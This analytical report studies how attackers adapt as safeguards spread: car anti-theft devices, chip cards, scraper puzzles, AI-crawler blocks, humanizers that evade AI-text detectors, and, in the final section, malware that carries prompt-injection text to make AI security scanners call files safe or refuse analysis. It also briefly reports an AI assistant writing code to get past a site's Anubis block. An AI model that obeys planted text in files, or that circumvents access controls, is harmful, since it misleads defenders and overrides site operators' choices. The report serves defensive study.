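After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell which cars were still covered. LoJack reduced thefts by 51% in a car's first year and by 44% in its second, so the drop in coverage made little difference. Perhaps 60% coverage deters thieves as much as 100%, or perhaps thieves didn't know that the service could lapse. As in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, adversaries respond to the share they believe is covered.

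The two countries differ in more than the visibility of LoJack. For example, more than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico took place at gunpoint, and the police there worked differently. Still, the contrast is what we would expect if thieves avoid protected cars when they can recognize them and steal less when they can't.

Visible protection can't push thieves towards unprotected cars if every car is protected. West Germany required steering locks on all cars in 1961, including old ones, and thefts dropped sharply. Cook and MacDonald attribute this partly to joyriders lacking the skill to defeat the locks. The United States required the locks only on new cars, from 1969, and any effect was too gradual to separate from other trends. When American manufacturers later had to mark the parts of some models, thefts shifted from new, marked cars towards older, unmarked ones.

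### Chip cards in Britain and America

A payment card's chip is much harder for criminals to copy than its magnetic stripe. Britain's version, chip and PIN, also replaced the customer's signature with a four-digit code. Around the end of 2003, one in six British cardholders had a chip and PIN card, according to Pinsent Masons' *Eight million chip and PIN cards issued to date*. By August 2004, chip and PIN had reached well over half of cardholders and almost half of shop tills, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN rollout gathers pace in UK*. By January 2007, it covered 97% of cards and 98% of tills, Security World Market reported.

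The industry's figures for losses on British cards come from Electronic Payments International up to 2008, PYMNTS for 2009 and 2010, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) for later years. Remote purchases are those made online, by phone or by mail order.

| Year | Counterfeit cards (£m) | Remote purchases (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 150.8 |
| 2005 | 96.8 | 183.2 |
| 2006 | 98.6 | 212.7 |
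| 2007 | 144.3 | 290.5 |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 328.4 |
| 2009 | 80.9 | 266.4 |
| 2010 | 47.6 | 226.9 |
| 2016 | 36.9 | 432.3 |
| 2020 | 8.7 | 452.6 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 423.5 |

Counterfeit fraud was still rising in 2004, when about half of cardholders had the new chip cards. It fell by a quarter in 2005 but reached a new peak by 2008, even though nearly every British card then had a chip. The cards still had magnetic stripes, so criminals kept copying these and moved the fraud to countries without chip readers. Fraud abroad on British cards rose by 77% in 2007, to £207.6 million, and the United States became the leading location, according to FashionCapital's *Fraud the Facts 2008* (2008). Fraud in British shops barely changed that year, at £73 million.

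Criminals also seem to have moved online. In the first half of 2005, remote fraud was 29% higher than a year earlier, while card fraud as a whole fell. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that APACS, the payments industry's association, attributed the rise in remote fraud to the success of the new chip-and-PIN cards.

But remote fraud was also growing because people were shopping online more. From 2001 to 2008, remote fraud rose by 243%, while the value of online shopping rose by 524%. These figures imply that remote fraud grew by about 16% a year up to 2004 and 21% a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about £277 million in 2008, roughly £50 million less than the actual £328 million. Displacement could account for that difference, but the estimate is crude because it assumes that nothing else changed the growth rate.

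America made the same change a decade later and more suddenly. Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* gives these figures:

| United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
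| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

If both fraud rates had stayed at their 2015 levels as spending grew, in-person fraud would have been about $0.88 billion higher in 2016 and remote fraud about $0.80 billion lower. By this estimate, criminals made up about 90% of what they lost in shops by stealing more online. The true figure is probably lower, because card fraud rates were already rising before 2015. Counterfeiting fell only from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, according to a Federal Reserve summary (2018), so other kinds of in-person fraud must have fallen too.

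In both countries, criminals responded mainly by shifting to remote purchases. The shift was already measurable in America when chips handled about a quarter of in-person spending, but that share isn't a threshold in the sense of the earlier models. Remote purchases had never required a chip, so criminals could use stolen card numbers for them at any level of chip adoption.

The later fall in counterfeit fraud on British cards, including a 72% drop in losses between 2008 and 2010, is harder to explain. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, credits the spread of chips to other countries, but America, the leading location for fraud abroad, still had hardly any chip payments in those years. Better monitoring by banks may have helped. Electronic Payments International reports that banks began texting customers about suspicious payments at about that time.

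The British figures show no sign that criminals found a way to copy the chips on a large scale. Counterfeit losses in 2025 were 97% below their 2008 peak, after nearly two decades in which almost every card had a chip. A safeguard can evidently become universal and protect a great deal of money without anyone finding a cheap way to bypass it.

Protection did weaken where banks relaxed it for convenience. Contactless payments, which usually need no PIN, arrived in 2007 and now make up 76% of debit card transactions, according to Credit Connect's *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone* (2026). Losses on lost and stolen cards have doubled since 2008, to £109.8 million. Inflation and the larger number of cards account for some of that increase.

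Who bore the losses may also explain why the industry spent £1–2 billion on chip and PIN and comparatively little on protecting online payments. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* points out that a few large banks tended to bear the losses from in-person fraud, while a great many merchants shared the losses from remote fraud.

### Passcodes, the second step

Two-step login asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, often a one-time code sent to the user's phone. British banks began using such codes to confirm online card payments. They had until March 2022 to apply this or an equivalent check, such as approval in the bank's app, with exemptions for small and low-risk payments. The deadline makes it possible to see how criminals responded once the checks were nearly universal.

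| Year | Cases of remote card fraud (millions) | Losses (£m) | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.42 | 452.6 | £187 |
| 2021 | 2.43 | 412.5 | £170 |
| 2022 | 2.22 | 395.7 | £178 |
| 2023 | 2.13 | 360.5 | £169 |
| 2024 | 2.83 | 412.5 | £146 |
| 2025 | 3.20 | 423.5 | £132 |

Cases fell by 12% between 2021 and 2023, then rose by 33% in 2024 and reached a record in 2025. Which?, a consumer organization, says the checks only briefly deterred card fraudsters. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into revealing their codes. This adaptation became visible in the totals within about two years of the deadline. Some criminals had probably adapted earlier, since banks were already sending codes for some payments before 2022.

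UK Finance also credits the checks with reducing the average loss per case, which was £300 in 2016. But most of that fall came before the deadline. The average barely changed between 2021 and 2023, and has since dropped as cases surged. Criminals are stealing smaller amounts from more victims, which makes sense only if tricking each one takes little effort.

Other things changed as well. Criminals can use a stolen code to add a card to a digital wallet, which has become a common way to pay only recently. They have also set up fake shops on social media. Card spending grew too, and total card fraud fell slightly as a share of it, from 6.3p per £100 spent in 2021 to 5.7p in 2025.

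There is little sign that the checks immediately drove criminals to persuade victims to transfer money themselves. Losses from that kind of fraud fell in 2022 and 2023. They rose 19% in 2025, but by then remote card fraud was rising again too.

The figures don't distinguish criminals who trick victims themselves from those who rent a ready-made phishing service. Better services could explain the 2024 jump, much as the arrival of Atomic Stealer could explain the rise in Mac infostealers, but so could many criminals learning the same trick separately. The figures also don't show an adoption threshold for two-step login in general. Bank customers had to accept the checks, while many other services make two-step login optional. Attackers on those services can also move to accounts without it, which may delay adaptation for longer than it did at the banks.

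### How far this carries to software

Hidden protection deterred car thieves at 2% adoption because running into it could send them to prison. Suppose an adversary gains g from each unprotected target, and loses L on average when a target turns out to have protection. If a share a of targets have it and the adversary can't tell which, attacks stop paying when a · L exceeds (1 − a) · g. The adversary should therefore give up above

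a = g / (g + L).

If a thief loses as much from an arrest as 49 stolen cars bring in, theft stops being profitable when 2% of cars are protected. If each blocked message also loses a spammer an account that cost as much as ten successful messages earn, spam stops being profitable when filters block about 9% of messages. A spammer who loses nothing when a message is blocked has no reason to stop until filters block every message. Most software safeguards only block the attempt, and attackers are often anonymous or abroad, so hiding the safeguard will rarely deter them the way LoJack deterred thieves.

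Hiding a safeguard also works less well when a bypass is easy to copy. A thief who found the transmitter in one car still had to search the next, but a software bypass can work for everyone who downloads or buys it. When a bypass is that easy to get, hiding the safeguard can make adversaries adapt sooner, as in the earlier models. This didn't happen with LoJack because thieves had no such bypass.

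When software blocks an attack immediately, the attacker learns that a safeguard exists. LoJack did not stop the thief from driving away, so the theft itself did not reveal the device. A service can similarly record abuse silently and close accounts later. This makes the safeguard harder to study, but some of the abuse succeeds in the meantime.

Chip cards stayed effective even though it was no secret who had them. Each chip holds its own secret key, so a criminal who extracts one key can copy only one card. One-time passcodes have a similar strength because each works only once, but criminals could reuse their methods of persuading people to give the codes away.

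## How scrapers and writers adapted to AI blocks and AI-text detectors

Anubis is a free tool that blocks scrapers by making each visitor's browser do a small calculation before a page loads. Any program that does the calculation gets in, because Anubis doesn't rely on a secret the way a chip card does. It still kept many scrapers out for several months in 2025, when few websites used it.

The programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis in early 2025, after Amazon's crawler had made Iaso's server unstable. A site running Anubis sends the browser a string of characters. The browser tries one number after another until it finds one that, when added to the end of the string, gives a hash (a fixed-length code computed from any input) beginning with a set number of zeros. Each digit of the hash can take 16 values, so the default of four zeros takes an average of 16⁴, or 65,536, tries. The site checks the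 answer by computing a single hash, then gives the browser a cookie that is valid for a week.

GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, had put Anubis on its code-hosting site by March 2025. Slashdot reported that only about 3.2% of requests, or 2,690, got through. Scrapers probably sent most of the rest, but not all, since people who have turned off JavaScript can't pass either. Other adopters include Codeberg, a nonprofit code host, and the archives of the Linux kernel project.

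In July 2025 the Linux news site LWN warned that Anubis might not remain effective. A month later Codeberg reported that many AI scrapers could now solve Anubis's challenges, according to the encyclopedia article *Anubis (software)*. Codeberg had been blocking those scrapers' network addresses only on pages without Anubis. It extended the block to pages with Anubis, and the crawling stopped.

Jonathan Corbet of LWN told the user brennen that scrapers always seemed likely to add the necessary code once Anubis got in their way, which was one reason LWN hadn't installed it. In November, three months after Codeberg's report, Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, also predicted that scrapers would adapt once enough websites used Anubis. At that time, Anubis was still greatly reducing the load on Brucker's servers. Some scrapers had evidently adapted while others hadn't, as expected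 under the model of attackers with different costs.

### The price of the calculation

Anubis is supposed to make scraping too expensive. In *Anubis* (August 2025), Tavis Ormandy estimated how much it adds to scrapers' costs, assuming one website for each of the project's 11,508 GitHub stars. A free machine on Google's cloud can compute about 2²¹, or two million, hashes a second. At 2¹⁶ hashes per challenge, it could solve one challenge for every site in about six minutes (11,508 × 2¹⁶ / 2²¹ seconds), and the cookies would last a week. Ormandy estimated that the computing bill would stay below a cent a month until several million sites used Anubis.

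This assumes that scrapers keep their cookies. Many send each request from a new address to avoid limits on how much one visitor can download. One commenter on frontpage, a mirror of the forum Hacker News, argued in a discussion of Codeberg's report that such scrapers must solve a new challenge every time. The cost is still small, since another commenter put the price of a server's processor core at about a cent an hour. The table is based on that price and Ormandy's speed, under the assumption that a scraper solves a new challenge for every page. The waiting times are based on the 100,000 hashes a second that the commenter semiquaver reported for an iPhone 17's browser.

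| Zeros required | Average tries | Average wait on the phone | Scraper's cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | $0.09 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | $1.39 |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 168 seconds | $22 |

A site drives away its human visitors long before it makes its puzzles too hard for scrapers. FFmpeg, a video software project, set the puzzle difficulty on its mailing-list archive to six zeros, which made the archive unusable on the phone of one visitor, semiquaver. K. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator at kernel.org, reported evidence that bots were solving puzzles set to five zeros, and found that at six only extremely patient people could use the site.

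If the calculation always took this little computing power, the computing power needed can't be what kept scrapers out before August 2025. More likely, few scraper operators had bothered to write the code. A competent programmer could write it in very little time, but under the threshold inequality, even a small effort to bypass a safeguard isn't worthwhile when the safeguard protects almost nothing the adversary wants. A 2025 security advisory, *GHSA-56w8-8ppj-2p4f*, is consistent with this explanation. It describes a flaw, since fixed, that made Anubis easy to get past, but only for a scraper specifically targeting a site with Anubis. The advisory gives the flaw a severity rating of 2.3 out of 10.

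The share of websites using Anubis when scrapers adapted to it is unknown. Stars are a poor count of websites, because people star software they never run and often don't star the software they do run. Even if each star represented one site, as Ormandy assumed, 11,508 sites would equal only about 1% of the million most popular. But the known adopters mostly host open-source code and technical discussion, so Anubis may have covered a much larger share of the pages that a company would want for training a model to write code.

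### Solving Anubis without trying to

Scrapers could also have got past Anubis without anyone writing code for it, by using a real browser, which does the calculation for a bot just as it does for a person. In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*) tested 12 automated tools on websites they had set up with different defences. Anubis stopped all three simple download programs, which can't run JavaScript, but none of the three tools that control a real browser and none of the six AI agents.

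An operator might switch to real browsers because so many modern pages need JavaScript, and defeat Anubis as a side effect. That would look like adaptation to Anubis, but its timing would not depend on how many sites used Anubis. Some commenters on Codeberg's report attributed the scrapers' success to real browsers. The time scrapers take to solve Anubis's challenges would help distinguish this from deliberate adaptation, because purpose-built code solves them much faster than a browser.

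Go-away, a rarer safeguard, could serve as a comparison. Andy (2025) wrote on a Debian mailing list that the code host SourceHut evaluated Anubis but chose Go-away, which doesn't rely on JavaScript challenges. Andy didn't know how well it was working.

Anubis's defenders reply that it was never meant to stop every bot. One commenter on frontpage called it good enough to shake off the dumbest crawlers, and the test by Fayolle and colleagues supports this. Running a browser takes more memory and processor time than downloading a page directly, so Anubis may raise a scraper's costs even when it doesn't block the scraper. A scraper that keeps its cookie also becomes easier to recognize, so a site could limit how many pages it downloads with that cookie.

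The program's challenge page describes the calculation as a "good enough" placeholder while the developers work on recognizing automated browsers, as quoted in the FreeBSD forum thread *What bizarre idiocy has lead to Anubus gatekeeping access to the Wiki?*

### Anubis in 2026

Writing a bypass has become even easier. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) describes asking an AI assistant to read a discussion in the Linux kernel's archives. Anubis blocked the assistant, which then wrote a program to get past it. If an assistant can do this in the middle of another task, a bypass takes almost no effort, and scrapers will adapt even when almost no sites use Anubis.

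Zakaria's main complaint is that people now bear most of the burden. A scraper can reuse one challenge's solution for thousands of pages, while a person may have to wait for a challenge just to read one. If visitors around the world solved 10 million challenges a day at two seconds each, they would together lose about 230 years every year, though the number of challenges is a guess.

At least once in 2026, scrapers got past Anubis without adapting to it. In August the site where developers work on Haskell's main compiler became overloaded. Magnus Viernickel found that bots calling themselves "Lightpanda" were getting in without a challenge, because Anubis's list of known bots spelled the name with a capital P. They used 1.4 million network addresses in about a day. Banning the name reduced the load drastically. These bots probably weren't trying to evade Anubis, since a bot that wants to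 hide usually gives the name of an ordinary browser. Anubis challenges bots that do this, but they are much harder to identify and ban.

Iaso has responded by changing the calculation that Anubis requires. The June 2026 post *I hate compilers* said administrators would soon be able to choose a different kind. In September, Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version would offer one that needs a lot of memory as well as processor time. This should reduce the advantage that graphics chips have over a visitor's phone. It won't stop a scraper that runs a real browser, but each solution should take more computing resources.

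### Cloudflare's blocks and the reward for hiding

Anubis spread as individual administrators installed it. Cloudflare, which passes requests between websites and their visitors and filters out unwanted ones, could reach far more sites by changing a setting. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Fayolle and colleagues cite a W3Techs survey in which 22.7% of all websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. The share that blocks AI crawlers must be smaller, because older customers didn't get the new default automatically and any customer can turn it off.

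The blocks depend heavily on the name a bot gives. Every request to a website carries a short text, the user agent, that says what software sent it, and the sender can write anything there. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited popular websites in October 2026 under 16 identities. In the main test they used the same software and the same university network each time and changed only the name. They got usable results from 4,705 sites:

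| Name given | All sites that refused it | Cloudflare sites that refused it | Akamai sites that refused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 0.9% | 32% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 27% | 45% |

OpenAI's software identifies itself as ChatGPT-User when it fetches a page for someone using ChatGPT. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, seems to look for bots in general, while Cloudflare's rule seems to target particular AI names.

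Blocking AI bots by name gives them an incentive to use a name that isn't on the list. Of every 100 Cloudflare sites, a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User could read 73, while a bot with an unknown name could read 99. Posing as a browser also works well. Chen and colleagues found that when software refused under AI names called itself Chrome instead, 61% of the refusals disappeared on a university network and 69% on a home connection. Posing as Google's search crawler did not help, and 21.6% of sites refused it. Google publishes the addresses its crawler uses, so sites can easily spot an impostor.

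An operator can change a bot's name by editing one line of text. Because this bypass takes so little effort, the threshold inequality predicts that some operators will use it even if very few sites block their bots. Chen and colleagues cite one AI vendor that switched to a generic browser name, but they don't relate the switch to how common blocking was at the time.

The incentive to hide is probably weaker for large AI companies than these figures suggest, because the researchers' ChatGPT-User was an imitation run from a university, not from OpenAI. To see how sites treat a genuine AI fetcher, they used Anthropic's to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages and declined another 14%, for reasons such as the site's stated policy. Sites blocked only 2%. A company that can prove its identity therefore gains little by hiding, while a small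 developer without a published list of addresses gains much more. Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests, which would let any operator prove its identity.

### How often bots lie

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, looked for bots using false names in 40 days of records from 36 university websites. If at least 90% of the visits under a bot's name came from one network, they treated visits from other networks as probable impostors. They found possible impostors of 18 well-known bots, but few suspicious visits under any one name. Suspicious visits made up 33 of the 9,103 under Googlebot's name (0.4%) and 381 of the 15,132 under the name of the crawler for Baidu, the Chinese search engine (2.5%).

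The true rate of impersonation is probably higher, because the university had already filtered out some impostors before they reached the records. The method also catches only bots that pose as other well-known bots, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that posing as a browser works better. The records date from early 2025, before Cloudflare's new default, so we can't tell from them whether that default led more bots to disguise themselves.

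Kim and colleagues also tested how well bots obey robots.txt, a file in which a website says what bots may visit. The file doesn't block bots that ignore it. On one busy site, they tried three increasingly strict versions for two weeks each. Average compliance, weighted by each bot's number of visits, was 62% when the site asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31% when it asked most bots to visit only one part of the site, and 26% when it asked them to stay away entirely.

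This fall overstates defiance, because many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before the file included that rule, while a bot is unlikely to obey a total ban by accident. The differences between bots are more informative. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot obeyed the ban completely. ByteDance made no promise that its Bytespider would obey, and the bot scored 3% for compliance. Automated browsers scored 1%.

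Blocking by name therefore mainly affects the bots that were most likely to leave when asked. When a site turns away bots that identify themselves, the disguised share of its bot traffic also rises, even if no bot has changed its behaviour. The shutdown of several botnets had a similar effect on the greylisting figures. To measure adaptation, a site would need to track the number of disguised visits as well as their share.

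### Detectors and humanizers

By 2023, universities were using AI-text detectors to look for cheating. Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so detectors classify it as human writing. Public leaderboards rank 11 to 14 of these tools every month.

A student who wants to pass off AI writing has to get past only their own university's detector, so adoption by other universities matters little to them. But each university that adopts a detector brings potential customers to the companies that sell humanizers, tools that rewrite AI text to evade detection. Wider adoption therefore spurs adaptation mainly through these sellers, as it does when criminals rent out malware.

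*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on the abstracts of 642 academic papers. About half dated from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. An AI model produced three versions of each abstract: a light rewrite, a second rewrite with the full article as context, and a new abstract written from the article alone. The researchers then ran all the texts through a humanizer, Undetectable AI, and tested them again. Where results differ between the two periods, the table shows them as a range.

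| Texts flagged as AI | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Light AI rewrites | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| New abstracts written by AI | 97% | 84–85% |
| All three AI versions after humanizing | 1.5–3.4% | 3.9–4.0% |

The humanizer defeated both detectors, so a user didn't need a separate bypass for each. Some of the flagged originals from 2023 to 2025 may contain AI writing, but the results for light rewrites are a problem either way, because a student who wrote an essay and had an AI polish it could be more likely to be flagged than one who had an AI write the whole thing and then humanized it. This gives honest writers a reason to buy humanizers too, so wider use of detectors could increase demand for humanizers even if cheating stayed the same.

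The audit's light rewrites did more than correct grammar, because the instructions asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Karr and colleagues also tested published abstracts, which differ from student essays, and didn't check whether the humanized versions still meant the same thing.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked whether humanizers preserve numbers, names and quoted phrases. They used the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, which had run 33 AI-written texts through 11 commercial humanizers and tested the output with seven commercial detectors. Twenty of the texts contained such details that a program could check. Depending on the humanizer, between 35% and 65% of these texts came out with at least one detail changed or missing. Many of the changes were to quoted phrases that weren't anyone's actual words, such as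 sample sentences in an advice article. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%.

Besides paying for a humanizer, a careful user has to find and correct these errors in every text. This may take a few minutes for a student with one essay, but someone publishing thousands of articles would have to check each one or accept the mistakes.

### Why the audits disagree

The 11 tools also varied widely in how well they fooled the detectors. On average, the seven detectors gave the best tool's output a 96% probability of being human and the worst tool's 13%. The worst was Undetectable AI, which had fooled Pangram and GPTZero almost every time in the test by Karr and colleagues.

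The two audits used different texts and different sets of detectors, and possibly different settings, any of which could explain the conflict. Or some detector companies may have trained their products on Undetectable AI's output. The adoption argument applies to detectors too, because a detector company gains most by learning to recognize the most popular humanizers. Running the first audit's humanized abstracts through newer versions of the same two detectors would show whether the detectors had improved.

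Researchers have built detectors to resist rewriting, with mixed success. Wang and colleagues tested RADAR, whose developers trained it against a program that paraphrases AI text. They also asked Jev, a general-purpose decision model, who had produced each text. The human texts came from US government agencies, and the AI versions had gone through a free humanizer. The team scored each detector by how often it rated a random humanized text as more likely to be AI than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. RADAR scored 0.65 and Jev 0.86.

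Jev would still be risky to use on students. When the researchers set it to flag no more than 5% of the human texts, it caught 57% of the humanized ones. At that setting, a university that checked 10,000 honestly written essays could expect about 500 false accusations, if Jev flagged essays at the same rate as government prose. Jev's advantage also might not last. Humanizer companies have had little reason to test their products against a model that hardly anyone uses as a detector, which could partly explain its good result.

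Anubis is the only one of the three safeguards with a dated first report of evasion, and even its adoption at that time is a guess based on GitHub stars.

| Safeguard | Adoption at first known adaptation | Delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anubis | Perhaps 11,508 sites (GitHub stars, August 2025); share missing | About half a year after release | Still stops simple scrapers, but not real browsers or AI agents |
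| Cloudflare's AI-crawler blocks | Missing | Missing | 27% of Cloudflare sites refuse an unverified ChatGPT-User, and 0.9% refuse an unknown bot |
| AI-text detectors | Missing | Missing | Two detectors missed at least 96% of AI texts after one humanizer; results for other tools and detectors vary widely |

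## Malware written to confuse AI security scanners

Since early 2025, some malware has carried text meant only for AI models to read, which has no effect when the program runs. The attackers hope it will make a security team's language model call the file harmless or stop analysing it. Adding a few lines of text takes little effort, so these attempts show how early adversaries adapt when a bypass is this easy to try.

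### How text in a file can change the verdict

Taking a suspicious program apart by hand is slow and repetitive. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how analysts began giving some of this work to language models. Early tools helped them read a program's code, and later ones could sometimes explain within seconds what the whole program did. By mid-2025, analysts were connecting general models such as OpenAI's o3 to their own software so the model could take part in the investigation directly, and some let it run commands.

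Malware authors have long hidden their code by encrypting it or by checking whether an analyst's tools are running. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, explains that text aimed at AI takes effect later. It does so after software has extracted the readable text from a file and sent it to a language model with the analyst's question. If a sentence in the file resembles an instruction, a model that doesn't strictly separate the file's text from the analyst's question may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. ESET's *GuardBreaker* attributes it to a design weakness in today's language models, which have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

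Some of this text is meant to make the model classify the file as safe, and some is meant to make it refuse or abandon the analysis. A refusal helps the attacker only if the security team's software then treats the file as safe.

### From a shared script to state-aligned groups

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, a short script from early 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Its author put a two-line comment for AI models at the top. Google describes the script as publicly available, according to Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack*, so other malware authors could copy the comment.

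Check Point Research published the first report of such an attempt, involving a different program, in June 2025. Someone in the Netherlands had anonymously uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with dozens of antivirus products. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the planted text and continued the analysis.

That program also looked unfinished. It set up resources that it never used, and it displayed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point's researchers thought it might be an experiment and could only guess why its author had included the text. Hendrik de Bruin, a security consultant at the company, told The Stack that the program was far below the standard of government hackers.

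Within a year, government-aligned hackers were trying the same thing. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that the researchers attribute with high confidence to a group of North Korea-aligned operations. The backdoor can steal browser data and a copy of the Mac's password store. It also contains 38 fake messages meant to make an AI system stop its analysis early or refuse to do it. The developers did little else to hinder analysis of the program itself, although they protected its communications well.

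Someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and a month later none of the site's static scanners, which examine files without running them, detected it. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* later reported that 29 security vendors detected a sample. The earlier lack of detection isn't evidence that the fake messages worked, because conventional static scanners look for known patterns and don't follow instructions in a file. SentinelLABS reports no test of the messages on a language model.

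Attackers have also planted such text in software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download from public collections. ESET cites the security firms Socket and StepSecurity, which found it in malicious Python packages from a campaign known as Hades. Some of the text was meant to trigger a refusal, and some to get the package reported as clean. In a separate case, attackers used sheer length in a JavaScript package to try to overwhelm the model. SentinelLABS mentions leaked code from another campaign, Shai-Hulud, that contains a string meant to stop Anthropic's Claude Code.

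In September 2026 ESET described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded and installed another program, which only this group uses, to deliver further malware. A comment in the script was meant to trigger an AI model's safety rules, so that the model would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. In other recent attacks, the group's malware had checked whether well-known analysis tools were running. The group evidently pays attention to how defenders examine its programs, and ESET infers that it expected the target to use AI in its defences.

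### Talos's search and tests

Talos searched for this kind of malware with CAIRN, its toolkit for finding malware that uses or targets AI. Fetterman (2026), in *Introducing CAIRN*, explains that the toolkit searches existing records about files and never downloads or runs a suspicious file. The records include text extracted from the files, their behaviour in test environments and the labels antivirus products gave them. CAIRN has up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. Rules then check each result for traces of AI, combinations of traces that suggest what the AI is for, and marks of known malware families.

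The study covers 84 samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. FRUITSHELL is the oldest family. In the 15 months after its first submission to VirusTotal, its comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts, which Talos attributes to at least four actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, so whoever wrote them copied only the comment. The nine included both simple scripts and an advanced collection.

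Some later techniques were more elaborate. *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter (Cadieux, 2026), describes one designed to mislead specific language models. Another of the four families, MANTLEMAZE, combines text meant for AI with a way of disabling security software from deep inside the operating system.

Talos also tested how often the techniques produced an outcome that favoured the attacker. According to Fetterman, the best techniques did so in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux gives the same figure for the techniques in general, but Fetterman's more detailed report limits it to the best ones, so the typical technique probably did worse.

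A 35% success rate is more useful in targeted attacks, such as the one in Ukraine, than in mass attacks. If readings by different security teams were independent, the text would mislead two teams in a row about 12% of the time and five in a row about 0.5% of the time. A model will therefore almost certainly flag malware that spreads to thousands of victims, and the team that runs the model can warn others. Malware sent to a single victim may be scanned by only one model, or none. Teams that use the same model may make the same mistakes, though, which would improve the odds for mass attackers.

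### How many teams use AI analysis

Surveys from 2025 give a rough idea of how common AI was in security work when these attempts began. ISC2, a professional association, surveyed 436 security professionals and reported that 30% had integrated AI security tools into their operations and another 42% were testing or exploring them. Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for investigating alerts, surveyed 282 security leaders and reported that 55% of teams used AI assistants for that work.

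Neither survey measured how many teams have a language model read suspicious files. ISC2's question covered many kinds of AI security tools, and Prophet Security's covered the investigation of alerts, many of which involve no suspicious file. The share of teams using AI malware scanners was therefore probably lower than either figure. Both surveys predate the state-aligned cases of 2026. Fetterman describes AI analysis as increasingly present in commercial and open-source tools, which indicates that adoption is growing but not how many teams use it.

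The share of teams with their own AI scanners may be the wrong measure, because one widely used service can expose a great many files to a language model. In April 2023 VirusTotal introduced AI-written explanations of some scripts in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. Someone submitted FRUITSHELL, a PowerShell script, to VirusTotal, and its author may have had that service in mind. If so, the number of security teams with their own AI scanners hardly mattered, and the relevant delay was the little under two years between VirusTotal's announcement and the first known attempt.

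### Why attempts can come early

The threshold inequality shows roughly how few targets need AI scanners before a planted comment pays for itself. In the earlier example of a million targets worth a cent a month each, suppose the comment restores 35% of the blocked attacks for two months and takes a dollar's worth of time to add. It pays for itself once one target in 6,300 has an AI scanner. If it restores only 3.5%, the threshold is one in 630.

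An attempt can therefore be worthwhile even if the attacker lacks a reliable technique or good information about adoption. This would explain why someone tried it in early 2025, why at least four actors copied a comment that they may never have tested, and why Check Point found an attempt that failed on both models. When a bypass takes a lot of work to develop, its developer has a reason to make sure that it works before using it. With a comment, trying it on real targets may be easier than testing it first.

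However, few malware authors add such text, which is surprising if the benefit is so large relative to the effort. Cisco Talos (2025) reports that its antivirus system finds 85,000 malicious files a day. At that rate, it would have found about 49 million during the 19 months of the study, and the study's 84 samples are equivalent to fewer than two per million of those. The comparison is crude because the samples came from a separate search that could find only text its filter recognized. But the technique would still be rare even if the true number were a thousand times higher.

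FRUITSHELL's comment also spread slowly, to nine scripts in 15 months, although anyone could copy it in seconds. Most malware authors may not have heard of it, or may not have expected it to help. Check Point's researchers describe malware authors as conservative, reusing old code that works and often not bothering to implement known evasion methods. Their reluctance resembles that of spammers who didn't program a retry.

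Some of the samples may also be tests or curiosities. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission. According to Fetterman, Google has reported FRUITSHELL in active use. Both descriptions could be right, because attackers often borrow testers' tools.

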